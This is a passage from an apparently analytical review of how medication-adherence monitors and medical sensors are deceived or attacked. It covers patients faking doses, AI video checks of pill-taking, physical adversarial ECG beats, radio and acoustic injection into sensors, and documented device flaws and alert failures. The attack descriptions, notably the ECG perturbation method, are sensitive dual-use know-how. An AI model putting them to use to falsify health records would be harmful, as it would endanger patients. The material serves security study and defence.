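Only one of another 135 participants, who knew that the recorder logged every puff, dumped doses in this way. This doesn't establish that knowing about the recorder made people honest. The 30 had been trying to mislead anyone who weighed their inhalers, and dumping is a poor way to deceive someone who can see when each puff was fired. A participant who knew the puffs were timed could fire the prescribed number into the air each morning and leave a perfect record. As *Aerosol Therapy in Asthma* points out, inhaler monitors of this type cannot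 identify such patients. Newer ones can also measure airflow and sound, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Optimization of Pulmonary Drug Delivery Performance*, so the patient would at least have to inhale.

Pill caps that record the time of each opening make deception more laborious. *Medication Adherence Measures* notes that a patient has to open the cap at the right time every day to fake adherence, but can defeat a pill count by throwing away all the unused pills at once.

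*Returning of antiretroviral medication dispensed over a period of 8 months* (Ngowi, Masika and colleagues, 2020) describes a 38-year-old woman with HIV in a Tanzanian trial who deceived her medication monitor for most of a year. Her pillbox reported each opening over the mobile network, and she opened it at about eight most evenings. The box, her own account and the pharmacy's pill counts all put her adherence at 99%. Yet every measurement during the 48-week study found more than 200,000 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood. After her death, relatives returned 151 days' worth of the pills she should have taken during the study, 45% of the total. Ngowi and colleagues could only guess that she wanted to please the nurses or to avoid the text message that the system sent whenever the box stayed shut.

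### Deceiving a camera

Faking a dose should be harder on video, provided that somebody watches the recording. In the Nanshan district of Shenzhen, tuberculosis patients film themselves showing their pills, putting them in their mouths and swallowing. Patients who uploaded enough videos used to receive about 90 yuan a month, and health workers also earned more when their patients' adherence was high. Guo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy*, had specialists re-examine 7,237 of the videos. They found that 1,584 lacked at least one of the three actions, and that health workers had approved all 1,584.

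An AI program that Guo and colleagues developed rejected 1,151 of them, or 72.7%. It also rejected 671 of the 5,653 complete videos, so patients who had done everything properly would sometimes get an unnecessary phone call.

An incomplete video doesn't prove deceit. Among the program's errors alone, there were 630 videos in which the patient put something in their mouth and swallowed without first showing the pills, about 40% of all incomplete videos. Many of these patients may just have been careless. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot detect someone who spits the pills out after appearing to swallow them, or who takes only part of the dose shown, so a complete video doesn't prove that the patient took the medicine. When the program rejects a video, a health worker phones the patient and records the answer as final, so a patient can still get a false record by lying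 on the phone.

Blood tests can help show whether patients who behave suspiciously on camera are skipping their medication. Bain, Shafner and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices*, monitored 53 people in a schizophrenia drug trial with a phone app that used computer vision to confirm each dose. Some of the researchers worked for the app's maker. People reviewing the videos flagged 19 of the 53 for behaviour such as leaning out of view, turning the phone away or spitting out the drug. Blood results were available for 28 patients who had received the drug rather than a placebo. The drug was measurable in an average of 78.9% of samples from the 10 who were flagged and 95.7% from the 18 who were not. The flags were therefore informative, though the groups were tiny and most samples from flagged patients still contained the drug. The app's own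 adherence figures correlated only weakly with the blood results (0.33, with a confidence interval that included zero).

### Attacks on the classifiers themselves

All these patients deceived the monitor without touching its software, which may be why nobody appears to have published an adversarial attack on a classifier of pill-taking gestures or videos. A patient who wants a watch to log a dose can drink a glass of water. The classifier identifies the movement correctly, but the assumption that the patient took the medicine is false. An adversarial perturbation would be more useful to someone falsifying another person's record, such as a carer who had forgotten to give a dose.

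Research on video classifiers in general suggests that an attack on a video-based medication monitor is possible. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a generator network to produce video perturbations that made a classifier mislabel the targeted activities more than 80% of the time. In many cases they could add the same perturbation to every frame, so an attacker would not need to match it to the patient's movements.

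The Shenzhen program would be harder to attack. One network detects pills in the frames, another classifies the action from the images and the positions of the patient's joints, and the program approves a video only if both networks do. An attacker whose video showed neither pills nor swallowing would have to fool both. Fooling either one would be enough to stop the program approving a genuine dose, but that only prompts a phone call. The app also does not accept stored videos, so the attacker would have to alter the picture inside the phone as the camera recorded it. However, the program deletes each approved video immediately to protect patients' privacy, so nobody could check the video after a successful attack.

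For watches, the experiments on everyday activities carry over in one respect: they show that small changes to wrist signals can mislead a classifier when the attacker has the model. Their success rates don't carry over, because a dose classifier, like a fall detector, has only two answers. The number of attempts differs as well. Nzeyimana, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *DoseMate*, collected 1,154 recordings from 20 patients in daily life, each lasting 19 seconds and beginning when the patient tapped the pill bottle against a phone. They hope eventually to drop the tap and let the watch classify movement continuously. Two hours around the scheduled time would then contain about 380 windows, and a single one misread as a dose would create a false record. If an attack worked on just 1% of windows, independently of one another, it would succeed at least once with probability

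1 − 0.99³⁸⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Hiding a genuine dose would mean altering the one or two windows that contain it, with no second chance.

Ordinary errors would cause trouble long before an attacker did. The team's deep-learning model had an average specificity of 0.95 in tests against movements such as eating and exercise. At that rate, it would detect 19 false doses in 380 windows without a dose. On the patients' own non-dose samples, its specificity was only 0.83, though each test included just 18 of them. Nzeyimana and colleagues therefore propose that the watch prompt the wearer to confirm each dose it detects, but the record would then depend on the patient's word again.

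### How a false record does harm

The most direct harm is that the patient gets no reminder. The Tanzanian pillbox sent a text only if it stayed shut, so opening it on time cancelled the reminder, and the report that nurses discussed with the patient every two months showed excellent adherence. This false record also made it seem less likely that she was skipping her pills, which was the most likely explanation for her high viral load. Her death can't be blamed on the record, because her doctors knew that her viral load was high, nurses counselled her repeatedly, and she died of meningitis after a switch to other drugs had brought the virus down to 44 copies per millilitre.

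A doctor in that position may conclude that the medicine is too weak and prescribe more. Guleria and Korukonda (2019) warn in *Clinical Impact of a Digital Dose Counter Pressurized Metered-Dose Inhaler* that asthma patients who only seem to use their inhalers can appear to have severe disease and receive stronger treatment than they need. It is unknown how often a false electronic record leads to such an increase. The extra medicine could become dangerous if the patient later began taking the full dose, for instance in a hospital where nurses hand out the pills.

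The evidence is much better for clinical trials. Bain and colleagues cite an analysis of eight psychiatric trials with 1,765 patients on active drugs. Blood tests suggested that between 12.8% and 39.2% of patients were not taking their drugs, while pill counts in five of the trials suggested between 0% and 5.1%. They also describe VOICE, an HIV-prevention trial that researchers stopped early because the drug did not seem to work. About 70% of the women had no measurable drug in their blood, although about 90% said they were taking it.

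The effect on a trial's result is easy to estimate. If a share a of the treated group takes the drug, and the drug reduces infections by E among those who do, the trial will show a reduction of roughly

a × E.

A drug that prevented 70% of infections would appear to prevent about 21% if only 30% of the group took it. Detecting the smaller effect would require about 11 times as many participants (1/0.3²). If the dosing records were accurate, researchers could see why the result was so weak, but false records may lead them to abandon a drug that works.

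These cases unfold over months. Tuberculosis treatment lasts at least four months, and the Tanzanian patient lived for 17 months after joining the trial. Missing one dose of most long-term medicines does little harm, and the people who check the records rarely act within minutes. Before Shenzhen began using the AI program, half of the videos went unreviewed for more than 23 hours.

*How Accurate Are Electronic Monitoring Devices?* notes that even small departures from the dosing schedule can lead to poor outcomes for transplant and HIV patients, so it would take fewer false records to harm them than to harm patients whose medicines leave more room for error.

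A wrong record can also cause harm on the same day, but the documented cases involve the opposite error, in which the monitor fails to show a dose the patient took. In *Self-Management Maintenance Inhalation Therapy With eHealth (SELFIE)*, two patients took extra medication because their inhaler data reached the phone late and they thought they had forgotten a dose. Data from ingestible sensors can also arrive late. The wearable patch detects over 90% of pills within three minutes, according to *Use of an Ingestible, Sensor-Based Digital Adherence System*, but can take up to two hours to send the record to the phone. The FDA label for Abilify MyCite, an antipsychotic tablet with a built-in sensor, advises against using it to track doses in real time or during an emergency, because detection may be delayed or may not happen.

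## Hardware experiments on real sensors

In a computer experiment, the attacker edits numbers that a sensor has already recorded. On a living person, a perturbation has to pass through the same electrodes, amplifiers and filters as the real signal, while that signal is still arriving. A few research teams have tried to interfere with working heart monitors, accelerometers, pulse sensors and room sensors. Most of them changed the sensor's reading, sometimes by a lot. For an attack on a monitor to succeed, the software that processes the reading must also produce a wrong result.

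### Why a perturbation that works in a file can fail on a body

An attacker who interferes with a live ECG has to prepare the waveform in advance. Chen and colleagues only simulated the attack. Ono and colleagues built equipment to try it, but first they had to design a waveform that would still work after transmission to the sensor.

Earlier researchers added perturbations lasting about five to 30 seconds to stored recordings. In that time a person's heart rate may change, or the person may move, and the perturbation then falls out of step with the heart. Ono and colleagues instead used perturbations shorter than a single heartbeat, which they called adversarial beats.

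The waveform also has to get through the monitor's filters, which remove any part of it that resembles slow drift or mains hum.

Many ECG classifiers label one heartbeat at a time, so another program must first split the recording into beats by finding the tall spike in each one and cutting around it. If the added waveform is too tall, this program detects it as another spike and cuts in the wrong place. The classifier then receives fragments of heartbeats and may output almost any label, which is little use to an attacker who wants a particular one. Ono and colleagues found that the simplest way to avoid this was to limit the waveform's height.

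The attacker also can't choose exactly where in a heartbeat the waveform will land. To deal with this, the team used expectation over transformation, a method that other researchers had developed for physical attacks on image classifiers. Instead of looking for a waveform that works perfectly in one position, a program looks for one that works well on average over many random positions and many different heartbeats. It searches for the waveform δ that maximises

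E[log P(t | x + Tₛδ)] − λR(δ).

Here x is one heartbeat, and Tₛδ is the waveform δ shifted by s samples within that heartbeat. P(t | x + Tₛδ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to t, the type of beat the attacker wants it to report. E is the average over heartbeats of all types in the training data and over all allowed shifts, with each shift equally likely. R(δ) measures how much of the waveform the monitor's filters would remove, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

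The logarithm makes the program select a reliable waveform over an erratic one. Suppose there are only two possible positions. One waveform gives the desired answer a probability of 0.99 in the first position and 0.01 in the second, while another gives it 0.5 in both. Both probabilities average 0.5, but the average logarithms are −2.31 and −0.69, so the program selects the second waveform.

Each time the program found a waveform that met the required success rate, it lowered the height limit and searched again, stopping when it could no longer find one. Even so, the adversarial beats were taller and more jagged than the perturbations that earlier teams had tested only on a computer. Ono and colleagues note that physical attacks on image and speech classifiers also tend to need larger changes.

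### Adversarial beats on a volunteer

The classifier in this experiment sorted single heartbeats into five types. On a test set with 100 beats of each type, it was right 93.4% of the time. The team made two adversarial beats. One imitated a premature beat from the heart's upper chambers, and the other imitated a premature beat from the lower chambers. Single premature beats of either kind are usually harmless, but several in a row can be a sign of heart trouble.

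In simulation, the upper-chamber version, which could add up to 19% of a heartbeat's full height, produced the intended label 65.4% of the time. The lower-chamber version, which could add up to 40%, did so 56.2% of the time. These rates may slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the team wanted waveforms that worked on heartbeats of every type, including the target type, and a beat that is already premature can be labelled premature without being altered.

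The physical test involved one volunteer with a healthy heart. The team made ten two-minute recordings without interference and ten with each adversarial beat, which they injected 40 times per recording over a wired connection. Their equipment first monitored the volunteer's heartbeat, then scaled the prepared waveform to fit and added copies in the same rhythm. The table shows the average number of heartbeats per recording that the classifier assigned to each type.

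| Condition | Normal | Premature, upper chambers | Premature, lower chambers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 138.6 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper-chamber version | 124.2 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-chamber version | 112.6 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

All of these heartbeats should have counted as normal, but the classifier labelled about 7.8% of the untouched ones as premature. At that rate, it would report more than 8,000 false premature beats a day for a healthy person, even without an attack.

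The upper-chamber version added about five premature beats to each recording, or 12 for every 100 injections. The lower-chamber version added about three of the intended type, or eight per 100. The lower-chamber result is clearer because the classifier never reported a lower-chamber beat in the untouched recordings. The upper-chamber increase is harder to judge because the classifier already reported an average of 11.6 premature beats in each untouched recording, and the averages come without any measure of how much the recordings varied.

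The usual figure for this experiment, three to five successes in 40 attempts, includes only beats of the intended type. But the version meant to produce lower-chamber beats also raised the number of beats labeled as upper-chamber from 11.6 to 44.9. If any abnormal label counts as a success, the 40 injections added about 37 abnormal beats. The interference evidently disturbed the classifier nearly every time, but the team could not control which label it assigned. The interference may also have disrupted heartbeat detection. The software found an average of 161 beats in these recordings and 150 in the untouched ones, though the volunteer's pulse could have been faster.

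This lack of control matters little to a dishonest clinic that wants to invent an illness, but someone who wants to hide an illness needs the monitor to report "normal" nearly every time. If a method could disguise 12% of a patient's abnormal beats, the monitor could still detect the other 88%. Ono and colleagues expect that their method could hide an arrhythmia if it targeted the label "normal", but they did not test this, and could not have done so on a volunteer with a healthy heart.

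The researchers suggest several reasons for the drop from simulation to hardware. The equipment added noise. It also scaled the waveform to the average spacing of heartbeats over a few seconds, so the waveform fit poorly whenever a beat came early or late. When the waveform landed on a heartbeat's main spike, the combined signal was much taller than the program had accounted for. The two sets of figures also aren't fully comparable, since the simulation used all five types of heartbeat and the volunteer should have produced only normal ones.

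### The journal version

In January 2026, the same four researchers published a longer study, *Adversarial Beats: Feasibility Study of Spoofed Arrhythmia in Automated Electrocardiogram Diagnosis*, in ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems, according to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* The title shows that they were still studying how to fake illness.

The study's main result is a success rate of 42.1%, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting. Both the figure and the definition of success come from this summary, not from the study itself. In 2021, the team counted extra abnormal beats, but in the new study it aimed to fake seven premature lower-chamber beats a minute, which could lead to a false diagnosis of a heart-muscle disease that such beats can cause. Over a full day, that rate would produce about 10,000 false beats,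 or a tenth of all heartbeats at a pulse of 70.

The 42.1% in the summary could mean two things. If it is the share of minutes in which the attack produced at least seven false beats, the new version is far stronger than the 2021 attack, which averaged about one and a half false beats a minute. If false beats came at random, that average would produce seven or more in only about one minute in 900, and reaching 42.1% would take an average of about six a minute. If 42.1% is instead the share of injections that worked, it is still about five times the 8% achieved in 2021. The summary doesn't give the reason for the improvement or the number of participants.

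The most likely attacker is now a patient rather than a hospital insider. OwnYourAI describes one who fakes heart disease to make an insurance claim and can try again after each failure. Retrying helps this patient because one convincing recording may be enough, but it wouldn't help someone who had to keep a real arrhythmia out of every recording.

### Radio interference and heart monitors

*Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) studied the effects of deliberately aiming radio interference at medical sensors. This is the closest anyone has come to hiding a deadly heart rhythm with hardware, and it was done before researchers began making adversarial examples for ECGs.

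Any conductor can act as an antenna. Digital circuits mostly ignore the tiny voltages that interference creates in them, but an ECG electrode picks up a signal of only about a thousandth of a volt, so a small disturbance can be as large as the heartbeat. If s(t) is the true signal and m(t) is the one the attacker adds, the device measures

s(t) + m(t).

An adversarial beat follows the same equation, with a small m(t) shaped to suit one classifier. The attack in *Ghost Talk* was designed to make m(t) large enough to drown out the real signal, s(t), so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the software behind the sensor. Filters offer limited protection. They can remove interference that looks nothing like a heartbeat, but removing everything in the heartbeat's frequency range would remove the heartbeat too.

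The team connected a hospital-style ECG machine to a patient simulator, a device that generates artificial heart signals, and set the simulator to ventricular fibrillation. In this rhythm the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes without help. The team then transmitted a signal imitating a regular heartbeat. After a minute or two, the machine showed a normal pulse. A monitor that relied on that number alone would not have raised an alert.

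But the conditions favored the attacker. The researchers had left two of the machine's leads unconnected and placed them close to the transmitter to make up for its low power. The printed trace still showed the fibrillation, and the false heartbeat appeared in only part of it, so anyone who looked at the printout would have seen that something was badly wrong. The patient was a simulator, so the experiment couldn't show how the interference would behave around a human body.

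In the same study, the team tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, one made in 2005, one in 2007 and one of unknown age. In open air, interference made all four devices stop pacing, as though they had sensed a natural heartbeat. One defibrillator also delivered a shock in response to a recording of fibrillation. But none stopped pacing when the researchers fully submerged the devices and their leads in salt water, which conducts electricity much as the body does. One defibrillator implanted in an artificial human body stopped pacing only when the transmitter was much closer than in open air, and the team ran only two trials in that setup.

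The salt-water result is reassuring for people with implants, but less so for people who wear a patch or a chest strap, because those electrodes are outside the body and not protected by it. But the conductors in these wearables are much shorter than the cables of a hospital machine, which should make them poorer antennas. *Ghost Talk* didn't test a wearable, so it doesn't show which difference matters more.

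### Sound and accelerometers

The accelerometer in a watch or phone contains a microscopic weight on springs. When the device speeds up or slows down, the weight shifts, and the chip converts the shift into a reading. Sound can also shift the weight, and the effect can be large if the pitch matches the natural frequency of the weight and springs. Researchers already knew that sound could disrupt gyroscopes. In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues asked in *WALNUT* whether an attacker could use sound to choose what an accelerometer reports.

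A well-designed chip would remove the effect, because the weight vibrates far faster than any movement the chip is meant to measure. The team found two common flaws that let it through. In some chips, the filter lets some of the vibration pass, and the chip samples it too slowly to capture its true frequency, so it shows up as false movement. In others, the vibration overloads the amplifier, which cuts off the peaks unevenly and turns a rapid oscillation into a steady false reading.

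Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 75% had the first flaw and 65% had the second. An attacker using the first flaw could control chips that sampled at slightly irregular intervals for only one or two seconds, and in the best cases for up to about 30. With the second, control could last as long as the sound did. To demonstrate this, the researchers made motionless accelerometers produce a trace that spelled "WALNUT".

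The researchers then tested complete products. A music file played on a phone's own speaker altered the phone's accelerometer readings enough to drive a toy car that the owner would normally steer by tilting the phone. A Fitbit One fitness tracker, sitting still near a loudspeaker, counted about 2,100 steps in 40 minutes. The steps earned 21 points in a rewards scheme, but the researchers didn't claim the points.

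The step counter is the most relevant of these products because it is a commercial wearable whose own software counted steps from a false signal. But it is also an easy target, since walking is a regular back-and-forth movement and the fluctuating readings produced by the sound were similar enough without any shaping. Faking a fall would require shaping the signal, because a fall is a single event with distinct phases.

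Hiding a real fall would be harder still. Trippel and colleagues confirmed on a vibrating platform that sound adds to the sensor's reading of the true movement and doesn't replace it. The impact would therefore remain in the signal, and the attacker would have to produce false readings that cancel or disguise it at exactly the right moment. In chips with the first flaw, the result also depends on how the sound lines up with when the chip takes its samples, which the attacker can't see.

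The device's case also affects the false readings. The team measured the same model of accelerometer inside two phones. Sound produced false readings of up to 2 g in one phone, about the same as in the bare chip, but only 0.4 g in the other. Results would differ again for a watch strapped to an arm, perhaps under a sleeve. The wearer might also hear the sound, since much of the frequency range the team considered is audible.

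### Has anyone fooled a worn movement sensor?

The Fitbit experiment used sound to inject a false signal into a wearable's accelerometer, and the wearable's software reported steps that nobody had taken. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* nevertheless describes physical attacks on wearable inertial sensors as "entirely unvalidated". The experiment fits the survey's own definition of a physically validated attack, which is one that somebody has demonstrated through hardware injection or in real use. The survey would have missed it because its search began with papers from January 2019.

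The statement may well be right if it is narrowed to say that nobody has yet computed a perturbation against a learned movement classifier, delivered it physically to a worn sensor and made the classifier err. *WALNUT* is not a counterexample, since nobody was wearing the Fitbit and the attack wasn't designed to fool a classifier. Still, the survey is weak evidence that no such experiment exists, because it also omits the adversarial beats of 2021.

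Researchers have therefore demonstrated the two parts of such an attack separately: Trippel and colleagues controlled an accelerometer's output, and Kurniawan and colleagues, among others, used recordings to fool activity classifiers. These results don't establish that the combined attack is possible, because the perturbations used against classifiers often change several sensor channels at once, each by its own computed amount at every sample. Sound gives an attacker much less precise control, since it affects every part of a sensor that responds to it. In the phones that Trippel and colleagues measured, the sensors responded in some directions of movement but not in others.

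Researchers could settle the question without putting anyone at risk by having volunteers or a crash-test dummy fall onto mats while wearing a watch, with and without interference, and counting how many falls the watch reports. No published study appears to have done this.

### Copying a pulse

Optical pulse sensors are easier to deceive physically because an attacker can put something else in front of them, as Wang and colleagues did in 2025 with their liquid-crystal device. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), which proposes identifying a watch's wearer by their pulse, argues that copying a live pulse signal is far beyond ordinary attackers, who would probably need a custom-made artificial arm that reproduced the victim's blood flow in real time.

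These two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of forgery. To pass as a particular person, a forger has to copy the shape of that person's pulse wave in several colours of light at once. Imitating atrial fibrillation or a healthy rhythm only requires the right timing between beats and a plausible wave. A medical monitor that relies mainly on timing is therefore easier to fool than a system that identifies people by their pulse. *Know Me by My Pulse* also suggests comparing the optical signal with the tiny wrist movements that each heartbeat causes, which a rhythm monitor could do as well.

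To hide an illness with a forged pulse, an attacker must place the forging device between the sensor and the wearer's skin and keep it there. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing sensors that nobody was wearing.

### Sensors that watch a room

Some fall detectors use WiFi or radar and don't touch the body. WiFall, which *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) cites, used wireless networks to detect falls as early as 2014. Such systems suit people who forget to put on a watch. But their sensors are also easier for an attacker to reach, since the signal travels through open air and may extend beyond the walls of the home.

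This probably explains why physical attacks have gone further with radio sensing than with wearables. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, separates attacks that alter recorded data from those that act on the radio signal itself. The first physical attacks on WiFi activity recognition used jamming, which disturbs the receiver's measurements without computing a perturbation for a particular classifier. A later method hides a small, designed perturbation inside ordinary WiFi packets, which slightly distorts the receiver's measurements of the room while the network keeps working. This later method is an adversarial attack in the full sense, and nobody seems to have done the equivalent with a worn accelerometer.

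Radio attacks face obstacles similar to those Ono and colleagues faced. The receiver cleans up its measurements before classifying them, and according to the 2026 survey of temporal attacks, some of the cleaning steps have no usable gradient. The attacker then can't work backwards from the classifier's answer to the signal, as PGD does, and has to find a way around those steps. The false signal must also coincide with the real WiFi traffic. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) cites a real-time attack on WiFi activity recognition that Kim, Panchagatti and Gerstoft presented in 2025.

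Some researchers see these attacks as a form of protection, as the title of that last paper indicates. A neighbour or landlord might use WiFi signals to track people's movements through a wall, and a perturbation that confuses the receiver would restore their privacy. The same perturbation could also stop an older person's fall detector in the building from working, even if nobody intended harm.

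Published success rates need careful interpretation because some describe control of a sensor's readings and others describe misclassification. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* gives a range of 70% to 97% for physical attacks. The top figure matches an experiment in which cheap reflective tags controlled a radar's distance measurements with 97% accuracy, its angle measurements with 96% and its speed measurements with 91%. The survey mentions this experiment in a passage on self-driving vehicles. Distance and speed also help to detect falls, but changing them means controlling a sensor's readings, as Trippel and colleagues did with an accelerometer. A classifier that combined them with other clues might or might not be fooled.

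Some attacks that respect the laws of physics are still tested only on a computer. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of its kind, compares white-box, black-box and universal attacks on several WiFi datasets, covering activity recognition and the identification of people. It allows only changes that preserve the natural relationships between antennas, channels and moments in time, which makes the comparison more realistic than one with unrestricted changes. But the attacks still act on recordings, so they belong with the better computer experiments.

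## Flaws and failures in devices on the market

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an attacker harmed a patient by perturbing the signal that a monitor classifies. A search of official security advisories, US recall records and news coverage up to December 2026 found serious flaws and some deaths after alerts failed, but no such attack. The search was partial and did not systematically cover documented harm to patients, so it may have missed a case described elsewhere.

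Official statistics weakly support the same conclusion. In December 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, relayed the health department's view that data on hospital cyber incidents do not show attackers commonly exploiting flaws in medical devices. Rare cases are still possible, and hospital data provide little evidence about a watch worn at home.

The incident that most closely involved emergency care was an attack on a manufacturer. In March 2026, a pro-Iranian group claimed to have hacked Stryker, an American company whose products include defibrillators. *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Maryland's emergency medical agency then warned hospitals about Lifenet, the Stryker system that ambulance crews use to send ECGs ahead to the hospital. The agency had heard from several sources that Lifenet was not working in most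 of the state, and it told crews to consult hospitals by radio instead. Its spokesperson later called the message a precaution and said patient care had not suffered.

Stryker denied that Lifenet had failed. It told customers in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the system was running normally but that some hospitals and software suppliers might have paused transmissions themselves. Both accounts could be true. If a hospital disconnects from Lifenet as a precaution, a paramedic's transmission to that hospital fails even though Stryker's servers are working. In that case, the response to the hack caused the interruption, and there is no sign that anyone altered an ECG. Paramedics could also read an ECG and describe it over the radio, a fallback that a person alone at home with a watch doesn't have.

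### Known security flaws

The best-known recent case is the CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec and also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. It displays vital signs such as heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure. On 30 January 2025 the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that outsiders could interfere with it. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), an intruder could crash the monitor, control it remotely or corrupt its data, and could do so to every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. The monitor also sends patients' data to an outside address once it is online. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor* rates the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

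Both agencies described part of the monitor's software as a backdoor, a hidden function that lets outsiders in. The security company Claroty disagreed. Its *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec's own manuals print the outside address and tell hospitals to set up a server at that address, which suggests that Contec was not trying to hide it. Claroty concluded that the design was careless rather than malicious. On 25 February 2025 CISA added a fourth flaw, which Claroty had reported, and revised its description of one of the others, but it kept the word "backdoor".

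Whether the design was careless or malicious affects how urgently to act and whom to blame. It matters less to patients, because a careless design can be as easy to abuse as a malicious one. Claroty's researchers had already demonstrated such abuse at a conference in 2022, more than two years before the official warning, by taking over a CMS8000 and faking a patient's vital signs.

In July 2025, the FDA announced Contec's eventual remedy, a software patch that removes all networking from the monitor. The patch blocks remote attackers but also ends remote monitoring, so staff can read vital signs only in the patient's presence. Patients who depended on remote monitoring need another device. The FDA had already advised them to unplug the monitor and stop using it.

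Neither agency knew of any attack that had used these flaws, and the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths. The FDA also advised staff to look for mismatches between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual condition. A relative who gets alerts on a phone in another city can't make that comparison because they can't see the patient.

The Frontier X2, a wearable ECG monitor, is closer to the devices that most adversarial research is about. CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (2026), published on 28 May, warned that somebody within Bluetooth range could start or stop the device's recording of an activity, or stop the device from working properly. They could also send false readings, including heart rate and breathing rate, to the wearer's phone app. CISA rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and warned that it could harm patients. The maker was still working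 on a fix. An attacker can't use the flaw over the internet, so the threat comes from people nearby, such as a neighbour or somebody in the same house. CISA did not specifically mention ECG traces or alerts, so it is unclear whether an attacker could use the flaw to hide a dangerous heart rhythm.

Two other advisories describe the possible effects more briefly. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* covers a home unit that transmits data from implanted heart devices. Flaws in the unit could expose sensitive data and let an intruder manipulate what it does. Medtronic (2025) published its own bulletin in July 2025 and updated it in May 2026, saying the update was unrelated to a separate intrusion into its systems that it had disclosed. CISA's *Qardio Heart Health IOS and Android Application and QardioARM A100* covers a blood-pressure monitor and its phone apps, whose flaws could let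 an attacker obtain private data or firmware files, or stop the service.

None of these flaws requires an adversarial example, since an intruder can replace the readings instead of perturbing them. However, flaws like the one in Qardio could help an attacker create one. When a monitor runs its classifier on the device, the firmware contains the model, so a leaked firmware file could give an attacker the full knowledge that most laboratory attacks assume. Extracting the model and building a working perturbation would still take considerable effort.

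### A patch that stopped sending

Two heart-monitoring services have lost alerts on a large scale without being attacked. Their failures are the best available evidence of what happens when a monitor detects a dangerous rhythm but no one is told.

The Zio AT, an adhesive patch made by the American company iRhythm, records the heart continuously and sends selected episodes through a small gateway to a monitoring centre, which notifies the doctor. The FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter dated 25 May, describes a built-in limit on how many episodes each device could send, with 100 marked by the patient and 500 detected by its algorithm. Once a device reached this limit, the doctor would learn of further episodes only from the final report, which iRhythm produced after the patient had finished wearing the patch.

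Patients had no way of knowing that a device had reached its limit. According to FDA inspectors who visited iRhythm in July and August 2022, the patient manual explained that the patch and gateway don't flash or make noise when working normally. They also stayed silent after reaching the limit. Doctors got a small notice on a report when a device neared the limit, but the instructions did not explain what the notice meant or what to do.

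The inspectors counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough for a notification but were not reported to the doctor while the patient was wearing the patch. Two of those patients died. In one case, the patient went into ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, and then ventricular fibrillation. The doctor had asked to be notified immediately of such events but heard about them eight days later. In the other, the electrical signal between the upper and lower chambers failed completely and the heart stopped. A third patient lost consciousness but survived 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, which the clinic learned about a week later.

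Every false detection also counts towards the limit, so a noisy signal early in the week could stop the device from reporting a real emergency later and delay help for the wearer. The inspectors also found that iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned devices without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data, which could reportedly count towards the next patient's limit.

When a patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm's system collected the ECG but nobody could read it. The inspectors looked at 39 such cases. In some of them, missing billing or insurance details held up the reports. iRhythm had known about the problem since at least 2017.

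iRhythm maintained that the transmission limit was a design limitation and not a defect, though it opened an investigation and notified doctors about the registration problem. The FDA replied that a limit which devices reach more often than expected is a defect. It also objected to the marketing. It had cleared the device for patients who were not critically ill and did not need real-time monitoring, whereas iRhythm had advertised it for "high-risk patients".

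It is harder to say how far the missed alerts contributed to the two deaths. The inspectors described the Zio AT as a contributing factor in the first death, but according to their form, such observations are not the agency's final view. The warning letter relies on a weaker legal test, under which a company must report any death that its device may have caused or contributed to. Ventricular fibrillation kills so quickly that even an immediate call to a clinic might have come too late. The tachycardia before it could have served as a warning, but the public records don't give the time between the two. The surviving patient's case is a clearer example of a lost opportunity, because 32 minutes is long enough for an alert to reach somebody.

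### Two years of unreviewed heart rhythms

The second failure affected a cardiac monitoring service run by Philips through its subsidiary Braemar. Patients wore a device that sent ECG events to the company's software, and technicians reviewed the events and notified the doctor when necessary. From July 2022 to July 2024, some events never reached a technician. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces this to an analysis step that was left disabled. The missing events included atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, and some met the criteria for alerting the doctor.

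Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem, and the agency put the recall in its most serious class. No device had to be returned. Doctors could log in to a website to see which of their patients were affected and ask Philips to reprocess the old recordings. Philips did not contact patients, and it did not use its usual urgent channels for any emergencies found by reprocessing, which were by then at least five months old.

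The number of people affected is uncertain. The recall entry lists a quantity of about 130,000 "with 41,282 customers", without specifying whether the 130,000 are patients, prescriptions or something else. Philips (2025) spoke of "a limited number of patient prescriptions" and said it had found the problem through its own surveillance of products in use. Philips called the cause a software configuration issue, while the FDA lists it as a use error.

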